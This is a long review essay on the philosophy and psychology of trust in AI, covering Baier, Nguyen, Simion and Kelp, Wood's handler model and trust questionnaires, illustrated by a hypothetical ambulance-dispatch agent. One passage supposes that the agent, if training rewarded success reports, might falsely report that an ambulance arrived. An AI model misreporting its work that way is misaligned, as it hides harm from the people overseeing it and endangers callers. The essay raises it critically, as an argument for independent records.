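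Most of what Schneier calls social trust is what Ryan calls reliance, so they differ here mainly in vocabulary. Both hold that humans must answer for what AI systems do. But Schneier's wording is more useful in a control room. If only reliability mattered, the controllers could judge the agent by its success rate alone. Schneier's trustworthy AI must also work in its users' interests and resist attackers, and a supplier could sell an agent that is right nine times in ten but does neither.

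Schneier does not expect the market to produce such systems. He asks governments for transparency laws, minimum security standards and penalties for the people and companies behind AI. He also wants universities, nonprofit groups or governments to build public models that are answerable to the public. These proposals do not depend on whether philosophers would call people's relationship with the resulting systems trust or reliance.

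### Whether an AI agent is still machinery

Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". By "artificial" she probably meant organisations rather than software, though the phrase could be read as an early exception for AI. Just before it, she gives firms and government bodies as examples of things that have wills in a generous sense, and Baier had used "artificial" ten years earlier for firms and nations.

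Even so, her generosity is a problem for Ryan's third step. A firm has no feelings apart from those of its people. If its policies and decisions are enough to give it a will, then a trustee need not feel anything, and AI's lack of feelings does not show that it cannot be trusted. Ryan could answer that any goodwill in a firm belongs to its staff, but he would then have to explain why developers' goodwill cannot reach users through an AI agent in a similar way.

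Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, which is designed for specific tasks, and in 2020 he regarded general AI as speculative. One of his reasons is that AI can display only emotional reactions that somebody programmed in advance. This is a better description of a system that follows fixed rules than of one that learned its responses and carries out many kinds of task. His other reason, that AI does not consciously feel anything, does not depend on the first, and an agent's ability to plan does not refute it.

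The version of the ambulance agent that sends out vehicles itself writes to Ana that it will warn her if an ambulance is late, and an hour later it reports that every vehicle has arrived. Ana's position differs from that of the colleague who eats leftovers, because she has turned to other work in reliance on a message addressed to her. Hawley's idea of commitment includes implicit commitments and those that come with a role. If the message counts as a commitment by the agent, Ana can trust or distrust the agent.

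A human colleague who broke such a promise would owe Ana an explanation. The agent could give one and even apologise, but it is hard to see what it would mean for the agent to owe her an explanation. Philosophers who reserve trust for people can say that the commitment belongs to the ambulance service, which chose to let software make promises on its behalf. That reply is reasonable, and it explains why Ana would be right to complain to her employer.

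Baier's special vulnerability is harder to dismiss. The agent has discretion over which vehicles to send, and Ana learns how it used that discretion partly from its own reports. If its training rewarded reports of success, it might report an arrival that never happened. The false report would hide the harm from Ana, as a dishonest colleague could, even if nobody bore her any ill will. She would have good reason to want a record of each vehicle's position that does not come from the agent.

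In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) extends the argument to systems that produce text. He asks only whether people can trust such a system as a source of information, and his modest requirement is that an informant must believe what she tells others. His example is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can safely rely on her lessons, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of them would feel betrayed on learning that she never believed what she taught.

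Pritchard argues that generative AI can't meet even this condition, because it does not understand the language it produces. He compares generative AI to a thermometer, which is neither honest nor dishonest. He says some future AI might meet the condition, but doubts that AI agents will, since developers usually build them on generative models.

Pritchard's condition on informants is plausible, but his claim about understanding is more doubtful, and he acknowledges that some researchers disagree with it. Learning from human writing does not show that a system understands nothing, since people also learn language from other people's examples. If such systems turned out to have beliefs, they would pass Pritchard's test without any change in what trust means, though they might still lack the goodwill that Baier requires.

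Pritchard also recognises a separate kind of trust in objects, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, and denies that generative AI deserves this either. A parachute could open 99 times in 100 but nearly fail each time it opens, and he thinks nobody should trust one like that. He is harsher than Ryan, who accepts that AI can be reliable, but Pritchard's objection here concerns how the system works and does not depend on whether AI has a will.

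### What a feeling of betrayal proves

If trust is whatever can be betrayed, then people who feel betrayed by machines might seem to have trusted them. Nickel defends a milder version of this argument. People get angry at a car that won't start or a computer that won't print, and not only at its maker. A prediction alone can't explain this anger, because someone who merely thought the car would probably start should be puzzled when it doesn't, and should revise her estimate. Her anger suggests that she thought the car was supposed to start.

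In Nickel's example, a gambler who bet on heads has no grounds for anger when a coin lands on tails, but a customer has grounds for annoyance when a good coin fails to register in a vending machine, because registering is what the coin is for. Nickel concludes that people can feel entitled to an object's performance without supposing that it has a duty to them, though he does not claim that it makes sense to feel betrayed by the object. This sense of entitlement is more than prediction but less than the trust that Baier described, and some philosophers think it is enough for trust in a machine.

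People can also be wrong to feel let down. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who trusts a colleague to remind her about a meeting and is cross when the reminder doesn't come. The colleague had no obligation to remind her, so the fault lies with the person who expected it. In a similar case that Ryan discusses, the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light while he is rushing his wife to hospital. He would feel let down, but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do anything else.

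These examples separate the question of whether people trust machines from the question of whether they should. If someone feels betrayed by a machine, that is good evidence that she trusted it as she would a person, but it is no evidence that the machine could betray her. Pritchard thinks people often do trust generative AI as they would a person, and that they are wrong to. Ryan also calls trust in AI misplaced, which implies that people do trust it. Stated carefully, then, the philosophers' claim is that people should not trust machines in this way, and a psychologist can accept that and still measure how many do.

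The betrayal test can't settle by itself whether an AI agent could be a trustee, because we must already know whether the agent has goodwill or commitments to know whether feeling betrayed would be fitting. The test may also exclude some real cases of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions parents who lend their teenager the family car in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible, although they think he may well misuse it. If he does, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed, yet many philosophers would say that they trusted him.

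### Three controllers, no trust in the agent

On this view, none of the three controllers trusts the ambulance agent in the full sense. What Ana calls trust is a belief that the agent is usually right. Her checks would count against trust even if the agent were human, because many philosophers think that close monitoring reduces trust or replaces it. Someone who asks a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows his car has stopped trusting him. If Ana were required to make the checks, they would be weaker evidence of distrust, but on this view she still could not trust the agent in the full sense, because it is a machine.

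Ben is right that he does not trust the agent, and he would be right to say the same of any machine. By Hawley's definition he does not distrust it either, unless he believes it has a commitment to rank the calls well. If he suspects the supplier hid the agent's faults to win the contract, he distrusts the supplier, which did make commitments.

Carla has never asked herself whether to follow the agent, but that alone doesn't rule out trust for Baier, who allows for unconscious trust, such as an infant's trust in a parent. Carla might be a good example of unconscious trust if the recommendations came from an experienced colleague who cared about the callers. Baier's view rules this out only because they come from a machine. If a wrong ranking left Carla feeling betrayed by the agent, Baier could say that she had been treating it as a colleague.

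## The view that a machine can be trusted without being a person

Some philosophers hold that machines can be trusted, and deny that a trustee needs goodwill or the ability to make commitments. Some of them explain trust by how the trustor handles her own doubts, and others by whether the machine does what a machine of its kind ought to do. Alessio Tacca compares three such frameworks and finds that they fit everyday language and the way people use AI, though critics object that they leave out the ethical core of trust.

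### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person no longer asks whether something will work. Someone who trusts the ground thinks about other things while she walks. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she relies on the ground just as much, because she has nowhere else to put her feet, but she doesn't trust it, so she tests every step.

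Nguyen defines trusting something to do a task as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that the thing will do the task, and also tends to dismiss questions about whether she should accept this. Nguyen borrows this two-layer structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who resolves to run every morning intends to run, and also intends not to reconsider when it rains. People need to treat some matters as settled because they can't think about everything at once.

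A person can trust something and still ask some questions about it. A scientist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about today's appointments. Someone who catches a friend in one mistake about a film may go on trusting him about films, and loses that trust only when any slight reason is enough to make her start checking what he says. Trust may also rest on good evidence or on none. A climber may trust a rope because it has held many times, while a toddler eats whatever his father hands him.

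The unquestioning attitude can also apply to people. After a head-on car crash, Nguyen thought as well of other drivers as before and relied on them as much, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. His loss is hard to explain with an account of trust based on goodwill. He proposes the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside trust in persons, and is more confident that it exists than he is about the details of his definition.

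Nguyen accepts that a failure of trust hurts more than a failure of reliance, so he has to explain how an object could betray anyone. His model is a person's own memory. She may feel betrayed when it starts to fail, although it made her no promise, because she had built it into everything she does. People also build phones and climbing ropes into their activities. An employee may be furious with payroll clerks who break their commitments, but she will hardly feel betrayed by people so distant from her.

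This explains why the feeling is so strong, but it doesn't give anyone grounds for a moral complaint. Nguyen agrees that a rope can't be morally criticised, and he calls the feeling alienation, which he considers a type of betrayal or something close to it. Baier could accept this and reply that Nguyen has described a different feeling.

### Carla trusts the agent and Ana does not

Carla follows the ambulance agent's recommendations and has never asked herself whether she should. Mayer and colleagues would take this as evidence that she doesn't trust the agent, but for Nguyen it is the best evidence that she does. He would add that her habit must be somewhat resistant to doubt. If a single odd ranking made her start checking, she would be in the neutral state he calls non-trust. A hiker is in that state if he walks without worrying but looks down as soon as the path gets rough. Carla's supervisor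 could tell which state she is in by watching what she does after a strange recommendation.

Ana says she trusts the agent, but she questions every recommendation, so by this definition she does not trust it. Nguyen describes distrust as an actively questioning attitude, which would mean that Ana distrusts an agent she speaks well of, and that seems too strong. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, mentions cases in which someone seems to trust a person while monitoring him. Nguyen has a partial answer if Ana checks only because her employer requires it. She may then have no tendency to question the agent, and would stop checking as soon as the rule changed.

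Like the walker on the muddy field, Ben relies on the agent while suspecting it. On Nguyen's account, unlike Hawley's, Ben can distrust the agent itself even if he thinks it has made no commitment.

Nguyen's account also shows why trust like Carla's is dangerous. By definition, it resists some of the evidence that would otherwise change her mind. This resistance saves her time on ordinary days, but it would also make her slow to notice if the agent got worse. Nguyen compares trust to an open border between two countries, which is efficient but leaves both exposed. He calls people technologically gullible if they let new devices into their lives too readily, and he points out that Google could change how its search works without its users knowing. The agent's supplier could likewise change what Carla does by altering the agent without telling her.

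In *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, Boyd (2024) doubts whether this account suits chatbots. People stop thinking about an alarm clock because they know exactly what it will do, whereas they consult a chatbot to learn something new. But to trust the agent, Carla only has to take for granted that its answer will be right, as patients do with a doctor whose diagnosis they could not have guessed. She doesn't need to predict which call it will put first. A chatbot's unpredictability is a reason to question it for longer, but people may stop anyway.

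### What a machine of its kind ought to do

We can't tell from Carla's attitude whether the agent deserves it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a difficulty with calling an AI system trustworthy. If trust is only a matter of knowing how well a system performs, "trustworthy" hardly differs from "reliable", but if trust requires goodwill, critics can call "trustworthy AI" a category error.

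In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) seek a middle position between the two views. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that a machine has obligations because it has functions. For example, a heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, even though it has no wishes and has made no promises.

A machine can get its functions from two sources. Its design function is what its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from the history of its kind. People still make knives, for example, because earlier knives cut well and were useful. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Suppose a designer deliberately builds a cancer-detection system that can't recognise the simplest tumours. It works as he planned, but it is not trustworthy, because people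 keep making cancer-detection systems to find tumours.

This gives regulators a reason for the requirements they list. Simion and Kelp think a system that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic system may need to explain less to patients, because a lay person would understand little of the explanation. How trustworthy a system has to be, and at which tasks, also depends on who is asking and why. A controller who mostly handles road accidents could rightly call the ambulance agent trustworthy while a poisons specialist denied it.

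The step from function to obligation is the weakest. The philosopher Dong-yong Choi objects that a machine can have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) that the obligation holds only when the machine is working in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs breaks no obligation. This narrows the obligation but doesn't show that it is the kind that matters to Baier or Hawley, since a heart that stops has malfunctioned without wronging anyone.

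Two other critics, J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, point to YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, which is consistent but not what most viewers want to know. The ambulance agent raises the same problem. If ambulance services keep buying such agents because the agents save wages, saving wages may be part of what the agent ought to do, whether or not it helps callers.

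### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) models the trusted machine on the combat assault dog, which is neither a person nor a tool. He proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque AI systems think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with these dogs, rather than as users. A system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Wood has in mind medicine and especially warfare, where mistakes can quickly kill people.

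Dogs and AI systems are alike in several ways that matter to the people who work with them. Training can make both highly reliable, but they may still do something unwanted. Training also shapes how they carry out a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch something will bolt after it, while a guide dog will first make sure that its owner is safe. Above all, a handler's trust depends more on long familiarity with the dog than on knowing how its mind works. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behavior.

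He is equally clear about the differences.

| | Working dog | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes of mistakes | Fear, frenzy and other emotions | Programming errors, bad or poisoned training data, electronic attack |
| Reach of one mistake | A single animal | Possibly every machine on the same network |
| What a mistake suggests | Usually something about that situation | Often a wider fault in the system |
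| Attachment | Handler and dog form a close bond | Too close a bond defeats the purpose, since armies want machines they can afford to lose |
| Sincerity | A dog can show it | It is unclear how a machine could be sincere |

Wood illustrates the worry about attachment with a 2009 news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The handler is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle. If an officer orders a strike and the handler judges that using the system would endanger too many civilians, the handler has to halt the strike. In return, Wood wants handlers to take part in the system's training, where they should try to trick and break it, and to have a say in its repair and retraining. They would then know from experience where it tends to fail.

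Wood's handler and Nguyen's trustor relate to a machine in almost opposite ways. Nguyen's trustor makes the machine part of her own activity and stops watching it. Wood wants handlers to remember that the machine is separate from them. He rejects a popular military comparison with the centaur, half man and half horse, partly because the image of a fused creature obscures the fact that the system can act against human intentions. By his standard, Ana is by far the best handler in the control room and Carla is the worst.

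The proposal depends heavily on familiarity, but Wood concedes that an owner also needs some technical knowledge to predict a dog well. A dog doesn't change overnight, whereas a supplier can replace the ambulance agent's software between shifts, leaving Ana familiar with a system that is no longer in use. Wood calls for research on how people respond to such systems but reports no experiment in which handlers' gut feelings caught errors that users missed.

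His account of responsibility is fair only if handlers get the training and authority he asks for. If the ambulance service called Ana a handler and changed nothing else, she would take the blame for errors she had no power to prevent.

### Who answers for a machine that people trust

Ryan feared that talk of trusting AI would shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt go further, saying that those who market AI as trustworthy often also claim that its creators cannot control it once it is released. They call this an attempt to evade responsibility.

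Viehoff describes a newer account of trust by Nickel, in which a doctor who trusts a diagnostic system gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose, but blames its designers if it fails. The philosopher Fei Song suggests trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it met Song's conditions.

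Viehoff uses conceptual engineering, which asks what a word should mean to serve people best as well as what it already means. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. He argues that a useful concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of people's feelings when trust fails, and allow for distrust. He compares a narrow concept, which covers only agents with advanced capacities, such as people, with a wider one that includes machines. He finds that neither would be clearly better if everyone knew which concept they were using.

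The danger Ryan describes is that people may call an AI system trustworthy in a thin sense and, not knowing the difference, still expect from it what they would expect from a person. Viehoff doubts that this happens often. He cites work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. If people did make this mistake, teachers and journalists could correct it by explaining the thin sense better, without giving up the word "trustworthy".

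Viehoff also thinks people would lose something by keeping the narrow concept of trust. Under that concept, a machine can be neither trusted nor distrusted, so a person who suspects it can only decide not to rely on it. But people like Ben more or less have to use a large company's technology, and Viehoff argues that they need to be able to regard it with suspicion and even anger.

The case for distrust is weaker than it looks, because the narrow concept still allows Ben to distrust the supplier and call the agent unreliable. He lacks only a word for suspicion of an unreliable agent whose supplier has been honest with him. People angry at a machine may also fail to blame the company that made it, as Ryan feared. Viehoff is only inclined to think that the benefits of distrust outweigh the risks, and admits the effects are hard to predict.

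His other argument concerns the effect of trust on the trustee. According to Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a trustworthy friend keeps a secret because someone trusts him with it, but trusting YouTube's algorithm won't make it give better recommendations. Although that is true of the algorithm, Viehoff answers that its designers may respond when the public says it trusts or distrusts their product, because they then know that people hold it to a higher standard.

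Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, would drop the idea of morally trustworthy AI. They argue that promoting it is unethical, because it encourages trust in something that can't be trustworthy, and unnecessary, because people can calibrate their use of a system if it communicates how reliable it is. This advice is sound on either concept of trust and close to what Lee and See recommended to designers.

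### Whether to build a machine that can betray

Nicholas George Carroll asks whether developers should try to give machines goodwill, in an article that OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises. He draws three meanings of trustworthy AI from Baier's theory. A trustworthy system might be capable of ill will but not act on it, might have friendly feelings towards people, or might treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act. Current systems do none of this, but Carroll thinks future ones could.

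Carroll argues that nobody should build machines that care about people. Even a steady disposition sometimes fails, so an artificial nanny that cared about a child could turn against the child. The parents would then suffer a betrayal as well as the physical harm. A merely reliable nanny can break down, as a bookshelf can collapse, but it cannot betray anyone. Carroll concludes that developers should choose the merely reliable machine because it exposes people to less harm.

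This is a good reason not to add feelings to a machine just to make it more appealing. But as a general rule, it leaves out how often each machine would fail. If a machine nanny that cared about the child coped better with emergencies its developers had not foreseen, parents might reasonably accept a small risk of betrayal in exchange for fewer accidents. Carroll also assumes that developers know which dispositions they are creating, which is plausible for a bookshelf but less so for a system that learns its behavior from training.

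### Facts, words or policy

The dispute with those who say machines can only be relied on is mostly about words. Ryan and Nguyen could agree that Carla has stopped asking whether the agent is right, and that the agent feels no goodwill towards her. She will do the same thing on her next shift whether they call her state trust or unquestioning reliance. Viehoff replies that the disagreement is real because the two concepts classify the same cases differently. If Kant's neighbours had stopped wondering whether he would appear, Nguyen would say that they trusted him and Baier would not. But we could record both distinctions by giving each concept its own label.

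The policy questions are more serious, and a government can settle many of them without choosing a definition of trust. It can make suppliers liable for faults, require records of every recommendation, and give controllers the authority to overrule the agent.

The choice between "trustworthy" and "reliable" matters to policy only if it changes what people do. Malle and Ullman's result is only indirect evidence on that question. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of controllers the same agent, describing it as trustworthy to one group and reliable to the other, and comparing how often they check it and whom they blame when it fails. If the groups behaved alike, the disagreement between Ryan and Viehoff would matter little in practice.

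## The view that trust is several things and not one

Most people who argue about whether machines can be trusted treat trust as a single attitude that a person either can or cannot properly have towards an AI agent. Pluralists think the word covers several attitudes. For example, an ambulance controller may trust an AI agent to rank calls correctly but not to admit its mistakes.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) uses a definition of this kind. The Commission's expert group, whose call for trustworthy AI Ryan criticised, took it from a 2018 paper by Siau and Wang. In the definition, which Wood quotes, trust can be a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both.

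The "or" in this definition allows two surveys to reach opposite conclusions about the same people. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in a hospital believe that a diagnostic system is competent and honest, but only 30 per cent are willing to depend on it for a seriously ill patient. Researchers who measured the beliefs could report that most nurses trust the system, while researchers who measured the willingness could report that most do not. Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the willingness as trust and treating the beliefs as reasons for it.

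Wood objects that the group borrowed its definition without analysing it. The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. These are criteria for developers to follow when building a system, and they don't explain what it means for someone to trust it.

The definition distinguishes believing something about a system from being willing to depend on it, and believing that it is competent from believing that it is honest. Research on questionnaires has mostly tested the second distinction.

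### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use and understand the many words about trust. They found that the words fall into four groups, which describe someone as reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. These groups form two larger ones, performance trust and moral trust. As Wood explains their view, someone who asks "Can I trust this person?" is asking whether the person has one or more of the four qualities.

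According to the HRI Scale Database's expert review, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), the questionnaire started with 62 items and was cut to 32 and then to 16.

| Group | Kind of trust | Two of the group's four items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Performance trust | consistent, predictable |
| Capable | Performance trust | competent, skilled |
| Sincere | Moral trust | candid, genuine |
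| Ethical | Moral trust | principled, respectable |

Sorting words into groups shows what people mean by them, but not whether people's attitudes to a particular machine divide into the same groups. People would put "tall" and "wide" in different groups even if every building in their town were as tall as it was wide. To show that performance trust and moral trust are separate attitudes, researchers have to find cases where one changes and the other doesn't.

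Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, looked for such cases with 798 participants. In each of four scenarios, a robot's behavior changed for better or worse on one of the four qualities, which made 32 versions with about 25 participants each. Responses to each group of items shifted with the change designed for it. But the overall pattern fit two kinds of trust better than four, one combining reliable and capable and the other combining ethical and sincere.

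Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, increased the number of groups within performance and moral trust from four to five: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. They describe the questionnaire as a measure of perceived trustworthiness and say it needs further validation. An expert review of this version, the HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), notes that the 2023 paper reports no reliability figure and no test of the five groups or of validity, and refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the detail. The division between performance and moral trust has better support than any particular number of groups.

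Moral words may also not suit every machine. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, 2021) describes a conflict between wanting a standard questionnaire for many kinds of robots and wanting to explore social qualities such as benevolence. An operator asked to rate a pump's sincerity may pick the middle of the scale because the question makes no sense to her, and her answer would then look like moderate moral trust.

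### The targeting system that ignores civilians

Wood uses a military example to argue against a single score. One AI system finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them very reliably, but ignores whether civilians are nearby. Another strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. The less reliable system may be the more ethical one, because the laws of war often forbid soldiers to strike a target they could easily destroy.

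Suppose an officer rates both systems from 1 to 7 on performance and on moral qualities. The system that ignores civilians gets 7 for performance and 1 for moral qualities, and the more restrained system gets 4 for each. Both average 4, although no competent officer would treat them as interchangeable.

Wood concludes that we should not expect to rank systems by trustworthiness on a single scale. How trustworthy a system is also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force may find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army may trust the same drone because it kills enemies reliably.

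Someone who prefers a single score could reply that the officer has defined the task badly. If the task is to strike only lawful targets, every strike that kills too many civilians is an error, and the system that ignores civilians is unreliable. This reply works if whoever defines the task has thought of everything that matters. But people often need moral trust in situations that nobody specified in advance, where they have to hope that the system, or the people behind it, will still show restraint.

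A commander who can deploy only one of the systems still has to weigh performance against restraint. The example shows that she should decide how much each matters for her mission, rather than let a questionnaire's designer decide for her by averaging the scores.

### The most widely used questionnaire

Most researchers who measure trust in AI use a single score, most often from a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system".

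Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. They concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the questionnaire's five negative items and average all 12, so that strong agreement with "The system is deceptive" counts as low trust. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust, so two laboratories can use the same questionnaire and report different quantities.

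*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2024) reviews the main trust questionnaires, and its 2023 preprint criticizes the one by Jian and colleagues in detail. Jian and colleagues reduced 176 words to 30, then asked 30 students which of these were close in meaning. They did this separately for trust between people and trust in machines, but Razin and Feigh point out that the questionnaire's final statements follow the word groups for trust between people.

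The groups for machines differed. "Integrity" stood alone instead of belonging with "honor" as it did for people, so Razin and Feigh suggest that for machines it may mean soundness rather than moral virtue. A controller who gives the ambulance agent a 7 for integrity may mean only that the software never crashes. Jian and colleagues also kept the most emotionally charged words and dropped more neutral ones such as "competence" and "predictability". Even so, researchers often use the questionnaire to measure trust in a system's capability, and its scores correlate well with those from questionnaires designed for that purpose.

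### Why consistent answers do not prove that trust is one thing

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting its internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to its different items agree. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r between pairs of items, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.8 for an established questionnaire. They warn that alpha rises with the number of items, and that a value above about 0.95 suggests that several items are redundant.

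A questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items measure more than one thing. Suppose that the seven positive statements all correlate at 0.6 with one another, that the five negative ones do too, and that the two groups do not correlate at all. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is then about 0.28, which gives an alpha of 0.82. That is high enough by the usual standard, even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things.

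Factor analysis is a better test. Researchers use it to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain which answers rise and fall together. In exploratory factor analysis, they infer the number of factors from the answers. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the factors in advance and test how well that model reproduces the correlations among the answers.

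Factor analysis can find only what the questions cover. If every question is about accuracy, the answers cannot reveal moral trust. Researchers also have to work out what each factor measures. If people who like a chatbot's friendly tone tend to agree with every positive statement about it, a factor that looks like trust may be liking. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether the score falls when the system gets worse, and whether it changes more than scores for related attitudes do.

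### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Two studies tested the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues on AI systems and reached different conclusions about how to score it. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed people in the United States two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) used short written stories about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant, a medical app and an airline booking app.

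| | Scharowski and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,485 | 270 in each of two studies of the full questionnaire |
| Fit of a model with two factors (CFI, ideally at least 0.95) | 0.952 | 0.96 |
| Error of that model (RMSEA, ideally below 0.06) | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| Advice | Report trust and distrust separately | Average all 12 answers |

Scharowski and colleagues also tested a single-factor model, which fitted clearly worse (CFI = 0.887, RMSEA = 0.157). Two earlier studies of the questionnaire had also found separate factors for trust and distrust. Two factors therefore fit better than one, but in both new studies the two-factor model's error was still above the recommended limit.

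The average scores look much more like a single scale. When the chatbot in the video answered simple questions correctly, trust averaged 4.57 and distrust 2.31. When it gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000, trust averaged 2.00 and distrust 4.81. The evidence that the two are separate comes from finer details. Trust and distrust were not perfect opposites, and people who reported more positive emotion had moderately higher trust but only slightly lower distrust.

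Both studies acknowledge that the wording of the items could explain the two factors, because all the items on the distrust factor are negative statements and all those on the trust factor are positive. Someone who tends to agree with whatever she reads will score high on both, which makes trust and distrust look less like opposites than they are. The earlier studies can't rule this out, because they used the same statements.

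Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Luhmann held that trust and distrust are different ways of dealing with uncertainty. Trust lets people take a risk without dwelling on what could go wrong, while distrust leads them to protect themselves. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Scharowski and colleagues also cite brain-imaging research that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

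The imaging research is weaker support than it seems, because trust and distrust could be opposite ends of one scale even if the brain handled them differently. Heat and cold, for example, stimulate different nerve endings in the skin, yet temperature is a single scale.

A more practical argument is that a single score does not distinguish distrust from having no view. Someone who has never used a chatbot and someone it has repeatedly misled may both get a low trust score, but only the second should get a high distrust score. When Ben says he does not trust the ambulance agent, his supervisor could use a separate distrust score to learn whether he distrusts it or has no view, though she could also ask him how sure he is of his answer.

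Scharowski and colleagues also argue that one person can have high trust and high distrust at once. In their example, a user trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to supply accurate scientific literature. But trust depends on the task, so the user may have high trust for one task and low trust for the other. To show that trust and distrust can occur together, researchers would need people who both trust and distrust a system for the same task. The controller who counts on the agent's rankings but suspects its supplier comes closer, though she may trust the agent and distrust only the supplier.

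McGrath and colleagues keep the single score mainly because the answers to all 12 statements agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.94. The example with unrelated groups of statements shows that a high alpha alone is a poor reason. However, the average correlation between statements in their studies was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Two unrelated groups of seven and five statements could not produce an average above 0.47, so the trust and distrust statements must have had a good deal in common.

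They also suggest that a more general attitude of trust may lie behind both factors. More answers to the same questions could not settle this, because with only two factors, a model with a general attitude behind them fits exactly as well as one in which the two are merely correlated.

Until someone settles the matter, reporting separate scores is safer, because readers can average two scores but can't recover them from the average.

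### Whether the questionnaires agree on one model

Razin and Feigh see more agreement among questionnaires than the different names suggest. In their preprint, they collected 173 experimental works published up to June 2021 and found 62 different trust questionnaires. About a third of the works used a new questionnaire, though many of these borrowed questions from older ones. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24 per cent had no published test of reliability or validity, and another 24 per cent had only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency.

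Razin and Feigh then compared 25 of the better-tested questionnaires that divide trust into several parts. They grouped parts that seemed to be the same thing under different names, which left ten factors.

| Factor | What it covers | Questionnaires that include it, out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faith in technology | A person's general attitude to machines before using this one | 10 |
| Familiarity | Knowledge of the product or its maker, including reputation | 6 |
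| Situation normality | Similarity to technology the person already knows | 6 |
| Emotional response | Liking, comfort or attachment | 11 |
| Shared mental model | The person's sense of how well the system understands their joint work | 12 |
| Capability-based trust | Confidence that the system can do the task reliably | 19 |
| Structural trust | Confidence that it will follow norms, agreements and laws | 9 |
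| Affective trust | Confidence that it will support the person's goals | 15 |
| General trust | Direct questions about trust in the system | 14 |
| Intention to use | Willingness to use the system | 12 |

Finally, they combined results from 15 studies that estimated how these factors affect one another. In the resulting model, general attitudes and earlier experience shape a person's understanding of a system. That understanding supports capability-based, structural and affective trust. All three contribute to general trust, which affects whether the person intends to use the system.

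Razin and Feigh measured how strongly each factor was linked to general trust using partial correlations, which show how closely two factors go together when other factors stay constant. The links were similar: 0.47 for capability-based trust, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust. They conclude that researchers who measure only trust in a machine's capability may be making a mistake. This fits Malle and Ullman's view that people care about moral qualities as well as performance.

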